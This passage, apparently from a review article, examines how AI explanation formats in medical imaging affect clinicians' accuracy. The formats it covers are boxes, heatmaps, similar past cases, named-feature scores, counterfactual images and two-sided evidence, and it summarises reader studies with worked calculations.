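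Training a detector is worth the annotation work when clinicians will act on the location it marks, especially for small or multiple lesions, where heatmaps are weakest. Arun and colleagues trained their pneumonia detector on 4,870 films with pneumonia. At two minutes a film, drawing the boxes would take about 160 hours. De Fauw and colleagues reduced the work by outlining a few slices from many patients. In a small trial on a third make of scanner, six outlined scans were enough to lower the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

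The buyer should also set aside time for annotation. If a hospital's own radiologists box 100 positive films and the tool hits 80 of them, the true hit rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a collapse like the one in *LocAnyMed* before any patient is affected.

If a network has never learned from drawn regions, its heatmaps are a debugging aid. An engineer can review a thousand of them, notice that they often highlight chest tubes, and then remove the tubes from the images to see whether the scores drop. A clinician sees one heatmap at a time and cannot run that test. Clinicians tend to like heatmaps, but Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found their effect on decisions unclear. If a vendor displays a heatmap, the caption should read "areas that influenced the score",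 not "location of finding", and the vendor should supply the hit rate for each finding separately.

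## What marked regions do to clinicians' accuracy

Researchers can learn how a tool's marks affect radiologists' readings only by showing the marks to clinicians and scoring their answers. The tool's hit rate does not measure this effect. Researchers have run such studies longest in mammography.

### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the older generation of software that marks suspicious spots on medical images. On a mammogram, CAD typically placed a small symbol beside anything that resembled a mass or a cluster of calcium specks, without giving a reason. Radiologists were usually told to read the mammogram first, then turn on the symbols and check any marked spots they had missed.

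Two large evaluations of US screening practice, published in 2007 and 2015, found that CAD did not make radiologists more accurate. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol et al., 2023) reviews several smaller experiments that suggest why. In one, radiologists with CAD were more likely to miss an abnormality if CAD had missed it. In another, CAD raised sensitivity for cancers that were fairly easy to see and lowered it for difficult ones, apparently because radiologists relied on the software most when they were unsure. When CAD's symbols were on the screen from the start, radiologists read faster and their sensitivity fell.

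The loss on difficult cancers is the most troubling of these results, and an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose a radiologist thinks a faint density has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the software leaves it unmarked, as it does 80% of harmless densities. The software marks 90% of all cancers, so the missing mark seems to lower the chance to 3%. But it marks only half of cancers this faint, so the correct figure is 14%. A radiologist who relies on the tool's overall sensitivity will be far too reassured about faint cancers, which the tool is most likely to miss.

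Current screening trials test much better software, but they seldom isolate the effect of the marks. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, and it also supplied risk scores and marks. The trial tested these together, so its results can't show whether the radiologists would have found more or fewer cancers without the marks.

### How a mark directs the search

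The eye sees fine detail only at the centre of gaze, so readers move their gaze around a film until nothing else seems worth a look. A mark can draw them to one area early, and once they have dealt with it, they may feel that the search is over. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues suggest that heatmaps let radiologists concentrate on some areas and ignore others. Taib and colleagues found that British readers' sensitivity dropped on cancers the tool had left unmarked, which is consistent with this account.

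Marks also tend to push readers toward reporting more findings and treating them as more serious. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, radiologists assessed CT scans for lung nodules, then saw the AI's findings and could revise their answers. They changed the list of nodules in 27 of 140 assessments, adding nodules in 23 of them. When they changed the estimated chance of malignancy, they usually raised it (24 of 32 cases), and when they changed the follow-up advice, they usually shortened the interval (8 of 12). Some of the added nodules were presumably real ones that the radiologists had overlooked. But marks will do little to correct readers' own false alarms if readers use them almost entirely to add findings.

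### Boxes against example images

The clearest figures on boxes come from a 2022 online experiment by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, the University of Maryland and St Jude Children's Research Hospital. They recruited 220 US physicians, three-quarters of them residents. Of the 220, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

Each physician read eight chest X-rays with a short clinical history. They opened each X-ray in a working image viewer before seeing advice from "ChestAId", which the website presented as an AI about as good as an expert. ChestAId was fictional. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was right for six of the X-rays and wrong for the other two, chosen at random.

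Part of the study compared two displays. Some physicians saw boxes around the areas that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw the patient's film beside a typical example of the diagnosis, supposedly from the AI's training images. Both groups also saw a confidence figure between 65% and 94% and could accept, edit or reject the advice.

| | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
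| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

The 7.5-point advantage of boxes with correct advice was statistically significant. Their 2.5-point disadvantage with incorrect advice was not, but each physician received only two incorrect suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

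Under the joint-accuracy formula from the first section, boxes give higher joint accuracy than example images when 0.075 × *p* is greater than 0.025 × (1 − *p*), which is true whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time. For an AI that is right on 90% of films, joint accuracy would be 85.9% with boxes and 79.4% with example images. If every reading is treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for the difference in clinicians' accuracy when the AI is wrong runs from 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Even at 11 points worse, boxes would still give higher joint accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 60% of the time.

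Average accuracy was higher with boxes than with example images because physicians shown boxes agreed with correct advice more often. Both groups did very badly when the advice was wrong. Of every 100 AI errors, about 76 would lead to wrong diagnoses with boxes and 74 with example images.

The researchers attribute the advantage to simple trust, or "reliance without verification". They measured this trust by scoring how closely the final diagnosis matched the advice and dividing by the seconds spent considering it, so quick agreement scored high. Boxes raised the score whether the advice was right or wrong.

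There is no sign that boxes helped the physicians reject wrong advice, as they should have if the physicians had been using them to check it. This counts against the explanation that the physicians agreed quickly with right advice because a box is quick to check, although Fok and Weld's argument about verification would predict such quick agreement. The physicians seem not to have noticed any effect, since the kind of display made no measurable difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses.

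When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the stated confidence was high, and radiologists only if it was low. This is hard to interpret because the high-confidence advice also came with tighter boxes. Non-radiologists may have responded to the stated confidence, the tighter boxes or both.

No group in this experiment worked without AI or saw the diagnosis alone, so the results can't show whether adding boxes is better than giving only the diagnosis, or whether the physicians would have done better without advice. Radiologists drew the boxes to imitate a very good system, so physicians rarely had the chance to notice one in an obviously wrong place.

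### A biased model with its bias on display

The earlier discussion of Fok and Weld left open whether an explanation that cannot confirm an answer might at least discredit one. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this fairly directly by training some models to be biased and showing clinicians heatmaps that exposed the bias.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read short accounts of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%.

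Six further cases came with estimates from a model, which was ordinary in three cases and biased in the other three. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as highly likely in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap.

| | Change from baseline, estimates only | Change from baseline, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
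| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw the heatmap were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (the table's figures are rounded). The difference was not significant, and its 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The experiment doesn't prove that heatmaps are useless, because recovering 7 of the 11 points lost with the biased model would be useful. But the best estimate is that the heatmap recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy.

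The maps gave clinicians a fair chance to notice the AI's bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they explicitly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour says clinicians could still be fooled because they have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

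Detecting a flawed model from its marked regions takes a lot of inference. A clinician who sees the ribs highlighted has to infer that the model is using the bones, remember that bones thin with age, and conclude that the model is estimating the patient's age instead of looking for pneumonia. None of those steps is part of reading a chest X-ray. A clinician who completes them learns only to ignore the model, and still has to diagnose the patient. Jabbour has since studied a different remedy, withholding some of the AI's outputs.

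### Adding a heatmap to a verdict

Unlike the experiment with boxes, several experiments compare an AI's answer alone with the same answer plus a heatmap. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, a method that reduces noise by averaging the maps from many slightly altered copies of an image. The neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's grade, and 88.5% with the grade and the heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues report that the gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

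Jin and colleagues state that the model was 88.0% accurate, so the neurosurgeons were already almost as accurate as the model before they saw a heatmap. Agreeing with it more often could not have improved their accuracy much. They would have had to catch its errors, and the heatmaps gave them little help with that. Of the decisions they changed in response to the explanations, 31% were wrong. Ud Din and colleagues describe a smaller experiment in which 16 orthopaedists were no more accurate when coloured heatmaps accompanied the AI's predictions.

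Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues examined more closely how readers use a heatmap. Their 92 radiologists, two-thirds from Iran and the rest from elsewhere in the study's European sample, each assigned a BI-RADS category to each breast in 15 mammograms. Eight of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. One group saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heatmap, and a third could open both a heatmap and a bar chart of how features such as the shape and margin of a mass had supposedly influenced the suggestion. Four more groups had all of this material, and three of them first watched a video that was favourable to AI, critical of it or both.

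Across all the groups, the radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Neither the explanations nor the videos made a significant difference. The radiologists opened the heatmaps in 83% of the cases where they were available, most often before looking at the suggested category. They looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases, so its failure to help is weak evidence against bar charts.

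Reading time seems to have mattered more than the display. Radiologists were more accurate on mammograms that took them longer than average. When they gave the right answer despite a wrong suggestion, they took 89 seconds on average, compared with 79 seconds overall. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that catching an error requires a fresh reading of the image. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps by hand, so they could not have revealed anything odd about how a real model reached its answer.

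In one experiment, clinicians' accuracy dropped after they were shown the tumour's location. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, had 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without AI and then ten with each of four displays, always in the same order. The first display gave the AI's classification, and the next three successively added probabilities, the tumour's location, and areas of high and low confidence within that location.

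Clinicians were about 74% accurate when the AI showed only its classification, and adding probabilities made no difference. Accuracy was about 7 points lower when the display also showed the location, and adding confidence areas didn't change it further. Clinicians were still more accurate with any of the four displays than with no AI. They found the most detailed display harder to understand than the simplest one and spent longer on it.

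The drop is difficult to interpret because the displays came in a fixed order. The clinicians had already judged 30 images by the time they reached the location displays, so fatigue or harder cases could have caused it. What kind of mistake they were making is also unclear. They agreed with the AI less when using the most detailed display, and since the AI was right 81% of the time, that alone could have lowered their accuracy. With the simpler location display, however, they agreed with it about as much as before. Rezaeian and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI answers, which would have helped to identify the kind of mistake.

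Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed X-rays of arms and hands to 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones. The participants judged whether anything was abnormal, then answered again after seeing a heatmap, and once more after seeing the AI's verdict with its percentage confidence. The AI was deliberately poor and got only 12 of 21 examinations right.

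| | No AI | After the heatmap | After the verdict as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap did not improve accuracy when the AI was right, and accuracy was slightly lower after readers saw it when the AI was wrong. On examinations that contained an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly after readers saw the heatmap and recovered after they saw the AI's verdict. Students were more likely than qualified radiographers to change their minds on seeing a heatmap (23.5% versus 14.3%).

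One reason may be that a reader who sees a heatmap without a verdict might not know whether the network called the film normal. Without AI help, the participants were more accurate on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right, so a display that helped them tell the two apart could have made participants and AI together much more accurate than either alone. These results warrant caution because each participant saw only three examinations and 40 of the 94 used a mobile phone.

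### Noticing unsafe advice

If explanations help clinicians catch errors, we would expect clinicians to study them more closely when the advice looks wrong. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) tested this with 19 intensive-care physicians in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*. The physicians were choosing drug doses rather than reading images, but the question is the same.

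The physicians wore glasses that recorded where they looked as they treated a mannequin simulating a patient with sepsis in a mock ward. They first chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then displayed an AI's recommended doses, which were sometimes unsafe, with four explanations, including similar training cases and the features that had most influenced the AI.

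Physicians looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 gaze fixations against 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the increase was on the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but the study had too few physicians (19) to establish a difference. They rated the explanations as useful, at 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how much they had looked at it. Another simulation, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, also found that physicians paid more attention to unsafe advice, but found no difference in their attention to the explanations. They stopped unsafe recommendations more often than safe ones, but still let some unsafe ones through.

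In the eye-tracking experiment, the physicians' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were close to the safe recommendations and far from the unsafe ones. They had already chosen a dose before seeing the advice, and an intensive-care physician can recognise a dangerous dose without an explanation. A wrong diagnosis on a chest X-ray is usually harder to spot, because "pneumonia" is a reasonable answer for a man with a fever and a cough. The physicians with ChestAId had also seen the X-ray before the advice, but they did not have to commit to a diagnosis first.

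### Where marks have helped

In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinical decisions reported an improvement. These studies cover several kinds of explanation, but heatmaps and related methods are by far the most common. Only six studies in the review explicitly tested safety, for example by including wrong AI answers on purpose. Two of those six reported a benefit, and both used designs intended to make clinicians deliberate, such as presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis.

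Ud Din and colleagues describe one of the stronger favourable results, from a study of real patients at three centres. Clinicians' diagnoses improved significantly when they used software with Grad-CAM heatmaps to grade narrowing of the carotid artery on ultrasound video. Heatmap design can also matter. In another experiment, 16 clinicians were more accurate with maps taken from a network's earlier layers, which preserve finer detail, than with maps from its later ones. Annotated chest X-rays have also helped physicians who are not radiologists, at least when the advice was correct.

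The evidence from emergency care is harder to interpret. *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia* (Carlile et al., 2020) describes how emergency physicians in San Diego used an algorithm that highlights signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays during the first wave of the pandemic. Ridley's *AI could help triage, monitor COVID-19 patients* describes the university's pneumonia software as overlaying a map of probabilities on the X-ray. Accounts of its effect conflict. Ud Din and colleagues write that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses. In ACEP Now's *Artificial Intelligence Tool Could Help Triage COVID-19 Patients in the Emergency Department*, one of the developers says that the doctors found it useful in a quarter of their patients. That doctors found the tool useful does not show whether their diagnoses became more accurate.

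Some of the favourable evidence concerns false alarms. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, four radiologists classified 200 mammographic findings as benign or malignant. All the findings were in BI-RADS category 4, meaning they were suspicious enough to consider a biopsy. The researchers had cropped each image to imitate a detector's output, so the radiologists did not have to search for the findings. They performed better with information about the algorithm's workings than without it. Four readers are too few to support a general conclusion, but the task is close to what a clinician does when software draws a box around a finding.

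As the first section reported, the British readers' specificity rose on cancer-free mammograms that carried a false mark, and the trainees in the study by Hong and colleagues dismissed many of the tool's false detections. A mark draws the reader's attention to one small area, and an experienced reader who examines a normal area closely may well recognise it as normal.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, published in May 2026, offers early evidence that the design of an explanation can lead readers of chest X-rays to look at the image again. It also points out that a clinician's final answer is a poor guide to whether they checked the advice, because a reader who accepts correct advice after a careful look gets the same score as one who accepts it without looking.

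### Which errors a mark can expose

Whether a mark helps a clinician to catch an error depends largely on what kind of error it is.

| The AI's error | What the mark gives the clinician | What the clinician has to do |
|---|---|---|
| It marks normal tissue | The exact place to look | Recognise the area as normal |
| It marks a real abnormality but misnames it | A correct location, which makes the wrong name more convincing | Think of other causes for the same appearance |
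| It misses a lesion and marks nothing | Nothing | Search the whole image |
| It misses a lesion but marks something else | A reason to stop searching | Carry on after dealing with the mark |
| It relies on a shortcut | At best, heat in an odd place | Work out what the network found there |

A false alarm is the easiest of these to expose because the evidence against it is inside the box, but clinicians may still miss it. In the study of brain scans described earlier, false marks misled inexperienced readers far more than very experienced ones. The experiment with ChestAId included one normal chest X-ray, which the false advice labelled as pneumonia in part of the left lung. Only 6 of the 28 physicians who saw that advice with boxes correctly called the X-ray normal, even though they could have seen healthy lung inside the boxes. Of the 28 who saw the advice with an example image, 11 answered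 correctly, but the numbers are too small for a firm comparison.

The same experiment shows how much harm a misnamed abnormality can do. When the advice described pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) as pneumonia in the left lower lobe, 10 of 54 physicians across both displays made the right diagnosis. An oedematous lung looks abnormal, so checking only whether the boxed area is white would not reveal the error. To check the name, a physician has to compare it with the alternatives, which a box gives no information about.

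Marks cannot help clinicians find a lesion that the AI missed. When physicians were wrongly advised that a film showing a hiatus hernia was normal, 10 of 48 found the hernia. More accurate boxes or sharper heatmaps would not have helped the other 38, because the AI had detected nothing to mark. The only safeguard is for clinicians to search the unmarked parts of the film as thoroughly as they would without AI, and evidence from mammography suggests that many do not.

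A buyer can estimate how many more cancers radiologists would miss because the tool left them unmarked. Suppose a tool marks 900 of every 1,000 cancers, and radiologists respond to the unmarked ones as the British readers did. They would find 39 of the 100 unmarked cancers, 32 fewer than they would find without the tool. The marks would have to raise sensitivity on the other 900 by 3.6 percentage points to offset that loss. The true loss is probably smaller, because the British readers saw unusually many AI errors. A hospital can measure its own loss by running a reader study that includes known cancers the tool missed, and scoring those cancers separately.

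## Showing similar cases, named features or arguments for and against

A physician choosing between pneumonia and fluid from a failing heart needs something to compare, and a box marking part of a chest X-ray doesn't provide it. Designers have tried showing past cases with known diagnoses, scores for named clinical features, altered versions of the patient's image, and evidence for competing diagnoses.

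### Similar past cases

To retrieve similar cases, a program needs a way to measure similarity. Just before its final layer, a trained network has reduced each image to a long list of numbers, the image's *feature vector*. The developer stores the vector of every past image together with its confirmed diagnosis. When a new image arrives, the program computes its vector and displays the stored images whose vectors are closest, known as its *nearest neighbours*. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction:

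similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, used this measure to help orthopaedists find fractured vertebrae on X-rays. The doctor first recorded a diagnosis. If it was "fracture", the program showed the two most similar X-rays with a fracture and the most similar one without. If it was "no fracture", the program showed the two most similar X-rays without a fracture and the most similar one with. It never gave an opinion on the new X-ray. The doctor always saw a case with the opposite diagnosis, whereas ChestAId's example images illustrated only the diagnosis it advised.

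One difficult X-ray showed a fracture of the upper front corner of a vertebra, and the program found a past case with a confirmed fracture of the same pattern. A doctor could compare the two and look for the same break in the same place. On another X-ray the fracture was barely visible, and the most similar past cases had no fracture. On a third there was no fracture, but the most similar past case had one. Misleading matches like these could cause a doctor to miss a fracture or order an unnecessary scan.

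An invented example with three features shows how this can happen.

| X-ray | Bone density | Angle of view | Break in the corner | Similarity to the new X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patient | 5 | 5 | 1 | |
| Past case, no fracture | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Past case, same fracture | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.92 |

The program ranks the intact vertebra first because density and angle outweigh the only feature that matters for the diagnosis. Real feature vectors don't have labels like these, so the doctor can't see why the program rates two images as similar.

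Sixteen orthopaedists each read 18 X-rays. Their accuracy was 78.8% before they saw similar cases and 80.9% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). They changed 16 of their 288 diagnoses, correcting 11 of their 61 initial errors and introducing 5 new ones. The experiment had no control group that read the X-rays a second time without help, so even this small gain may not have come from the similar cases. The six residents rated the cases as more useful than the ten specialists did, but none of the residents became more accurate, while six of the specialists did.

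### Named clinical features

A *concept bottleneck* model first scores features that clinicians already use, then calculates the diagnosis from those scores alone. The retinal tissue map described earlier follows the same principle but uses drawn areas instead of named features. The main drawback is that experts have to label the features in each training image as well as the diagnosis.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a tool for skin lesions that combines image features with a calculation called *weight of evidence*. The weight measures how far a feature shifts the odds of a diagnosis *h*:

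weight = log [P(feature | *h*) / P(feature | not *h*)]

Adding weights is the same as multiplying odds, which is easier to follow. Suppose a mole has a 10% chance of being melanoma before anyone considers its features, which is odds of 1 to 9. The tool then reports three features, with invented frequencies:

| Feature | Share of melanomas with it | Share of harmless moles with it | Effect on the odds of melanoma |
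|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular pigment network | 60% | 20% | × 3 |
| Blue-white veil (a hazy bluish patch) | 30% | 3% | × 10 |
| Symmetrical shape | 20% | 60% | ÷ 3 |

The odds become 10 to 9, a chance of about 53%. A dermatologist can check each feature against the photograph. If the "veil" turns out to be glare from the lens, removing it from the calculation brings the chance back to 10%. The calculation assumes that the features occur independently within each diagnosis. If irregular pigment and a veil tend to occur together, the calculation counts some of the same evidence twice.

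The typical failure of these models is *leakage*, in which a feature's score carries information unrelated to the feature. Suppose a specialist clinic, where melanoma is common, photographs every lesion beside a ruler. A network trained on features and diagnoses together could learn to score irregular pigment at 0.85 when there is a ruler and 0.80 when there isn't. The screen shows "irregular pigment: present" either way, but the second stage can use the difference. The dermatologist confirms that the pigment is irregular but cannot tell that the ruler affected the diagnosis. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage leaves much less room for leakage but usually reduces accuracy somewhat. A buyer should ask whether the second stage receives exactly the values shown on the screen.

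Developers can also look for named features in a network they have already trained. A method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) takes images with and without a feature, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them, and measures whether a step in that direction raises the score for the diagnosis. A positive result shows that the network is sensitive to the feature, but the network may also rely on other features.

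The largest clinical evaluation of named features that Ud Din and colleagues found involved 46 clinicians and fetal growth scans at six hospitals. The clinicians judged explanations based on anatomical landmarks and image quality useful in 75% of cases. That rating doesn't show whether they caught more errors. In a study of six clinicians, feature scores and typical examples raised their confidence in the AI's wrong predictions as well as its right ones.

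### Altered images

A *counterfactual image* is the patient's own image, changed just enough to change the network's answer. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested a method called Latent Shift, which works as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and rebuild them, turns the X-ray into a short code.
2. The program calculates which change to the code would lower the score for the diagnosis fastest.
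3. It shifts the code in that direction by increasing amounts and rebuilds the image each time.
4. It plays the rebuilt images as a looping video, in which the radiologist can watch the supposed abnormality fade.

Changing the code instead of the pixels matters because a program can often reverse a network's answer with pixel changes too faint for anyone to see.

In the experiment, the network sometimes mistook a port implanted under the skin for giving drugs for a mass. The video showed the port shrinking as the score fell, which made the mistake obvious. This directly tests the intervention claim from the section on producing marks, that changing this part of the image would change the output. A radiologist can interpret the result without knowing about gradients.

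Two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 of the network's positive findings, half of which were false alarms, on a scale from 1 to 5. They rated each finding once with the video and once with three conventional heatmaps. With the video, their confidence was 0.15 points higher for correct findings (p = 0.01) and 0.04 points higher for false alarms (p = 0.57). The gap between the two, which helps a radiologist tell them apart, therefore grew by only 0.11 points. For masses it grew by 0.40, because confidence in false alarms fell. The ports probably explain some of that fall, since a radiologist recognises a port at once when the network misclassifies it as a mass. But when the network misclassifies a harmless shadow as disease, the video shows the shadow fading, much as it would if the disease were real.

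Unrealistic images are the best-known problem with this approach. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) describes how some earlier programs made a diseased retina look healthy by drawing unnatural blood vessels over the damage. The team's method uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. At each step, this model moves the image towards a natural-looking retina, a classifier moves it towards the chosen diagnosis, and a penalty keeps it close to the patient's original. Eye specialists and AI researchers could not tell the resulting colour photographs of the retina from real ones, but they could pick out the generated cross-sectional scans more often than chance. Each photograph took just over a minute to produce, and the team suggests using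 them to teach clinicians and patients.

More realistic generated images can contain errors that are harder to notice than unnatural blood vessels. If enlarged hearts and fluid around the lungs often occur together in the training images, a generator used to remove the fluid may also shrink the heart because the result looks more natural. A radiologist would then conclude that the classifier had used the size of the heart, even if it had not.

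### Evidence for both sides

A classifier that separates "fracture" from "no fracture" has an output for each answer, so a heatmap method can produce a map for each. *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice* (Pe, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways of making such pairs for spinal X-rays. The first takes both maps from a single network. The second takes the "fracture" map from a network tuned to miss few fractures and the "no fracture" map from one tuned to raise few false alarms. The third uses autoencoders trained to imitate the single network's maps, and its maps overlapped best with the fractures that four radiologists had outlined.

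That comparison could test only the "fracture" maps, because nobody can outline an absent fracture. A "no fracture" map might highlight the smooth edge of one vertebra, but that does not rule out a break elsewhere. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, Fregosi calls the two explanations perorative, meaning that each is meant to argue persuasively for its answer and need not be factual.

Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested paired maps with eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists. They call the design "judicial" because the clinician, like a judge, considers both sides before deciding. Each reader diagnosed 18 difficult X-rays alone, then saw both maps and could revise the diagnosis. Across all readers, accuracy with the maps was no worse than without them. It rose significantly only among experienced readers on complex cases (p = 0.045). Cabitza and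 colleagues report an accuracy increase of 0.24, probably for this group. Less experienced readers gained little, perhaps because weighing two explanations took too much effort.

One significant result in a subgroup of 16 readers is weak evidence. The experiment also had no group that saw a single recommendation, so it can't show that paired maps reduce overreliance. Fregosi has planned that comparison, with at least 50 clinicians and medical students and a simulated AI whose single recommendations are right 80% of the time. She predicts that participants will be more accurate with the single recommendation but feel more responsible for their decisions with the two-sided display. Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) were still collecting data when they described the study.

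Two-sided displays work worst when the diagnosis is clear. Suppose the man with the cough has a dense white patch in his right lung, and the tool's well-calibrated estimate of pneumonia is 98%. The designer still has to put something in the panel headed "no pneumonia", perhaps a map of the clear left lung. Two panels of equal size make the question look open, and a cautious physician might order a CT scan before starting antibiotics. The judicial experiment could not have revealed this problem, because all its X-rays were difficult. It would help to show the strength of the evidence on each side, as the weights in the melanoma example do.

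### Evidence for the clinician's own hypothesis

Tim Miller objects to the usual approach, in which an AI recommends an answer and then justifies it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he proposes *evaluative AI*. The tool may narrow the list of possible diagnoses or suggest new ones, but it doesn't have to recommend any of them. The clinician chooses a diagnosis to examine, asks for the evidence for and against it, and can ask what favours it over a particular alternative.

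For the man with the cough, a physician might ask what favours pneumonia over heart failure. Fever would favour pneumonia, while an enlarged heart and fluid around both lungs would favour heart failure. Breathlessness would not help much, because both conditions cause it. Comparing the diagnoses in this way answers Fok and Weld's point that evidence for one diagnosis does not show that it is more likely than another. But if the man actually has a blood clot in the lung and neither the physician nor the tool lists it, comparing the other two will only make a wrong diagnosis look better supported.

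Behavioural experiments on evaluative AI, which shows evidence for and against each option, have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people who saw this evidence decided more accurately and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, though they also rejected good evidence from the AI slightly more often. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, and its participants made little use of the evidence. This points to a practical weakness, since evidence can't improve decisions if people don't use it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also warns that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

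In interviews for *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on medical emergencies, some clinicians found risk levels hard to interpret without explicit advice. One imagined seeing "medium risk" and wondering, "is it recommended, or is it not?" Others wanted to be free to ignore any recommendation they thought was wrong.

The experiment with similar vertebral X-rays comes closest to a clinical test of Miller's proposal, because the program selected its cases in response to the doctor's own diagnosis. The effect was small, but the program may have had little to add. Pe and colleagues trained a fracture classifier that was right on 77% of its test images, about the same as the orthopaedists' unaided 79% on theirs, so doctors would lose very little by not seeing such a classifier's verdict.

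Withholding the verdict does more harm when the tool is more accurate. Suppose physicians are right 80% of the time alone and 85% of the time with evidence for and against a diagnosis, while the tool is right 95% of the time. Physicians who saw only the evidence would make 150 errors per 1,000 patients, while those who always followed the verdict would make 50, even though they would catch none of the tool's errors. The case for evaluative AI is therefore strongest where the tool is no more accurate than its users, or where its accuracy on local patients is unknown.

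### Do examples and named features beat heatmaps?

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, of which 37 tested heatmaps or related methods, 11 tested examples (which they take to include counterfactual images) and six tested named features. They report that heatmaps mostly improved clinicians' opinion of the AI, while examples and named features showed more promise for improving decisions as well.

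The evidence for this is thin. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, and only four took place in prospective clinical use. Eleven considered safety at all. The studies that favour examples also turn out to be weaker than the review suggests:

| Evidence for examples | How the review presents it | What the study did |
|---|---|---|
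| Counterfactual images against two kinds of heatmap, 118 participants | The strongest evidence, though from non-experts | Recruited participants online, eight of whom had experience in health care, and asked them to predict the AI's answers |
| Similar vertebral X-rays, 16 orthopaedists | A significant gain in accuracy | Found a gain of 2.1 points that was not significant |
| Judicial display | An example-based method that beat a single prediction, with ten readers | Showed 16 readers a pair of heatmaps and compared them with unaided reading |

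The last row matters most for the comparison. If the judicial result holds up, it is evidence that heatmaps can help when shown in opposing pairs. The review's discussion of heatmaps also includes the study in which feature scores and typical examples raised confidence in wrong predictions, although that result counts against the alternatives to heatmaps.

The best argument for named features comes from three studies of prostate MRI. Two of them, each with ten readers, found heatmaps unhelpful, and radiologists in one complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places. The third, with seven readers, reported better understanding, trust and scoring accuracy with interactive explanations based on named features. All three used the same task but differed in design, so the type of explanation may not account for the different results.

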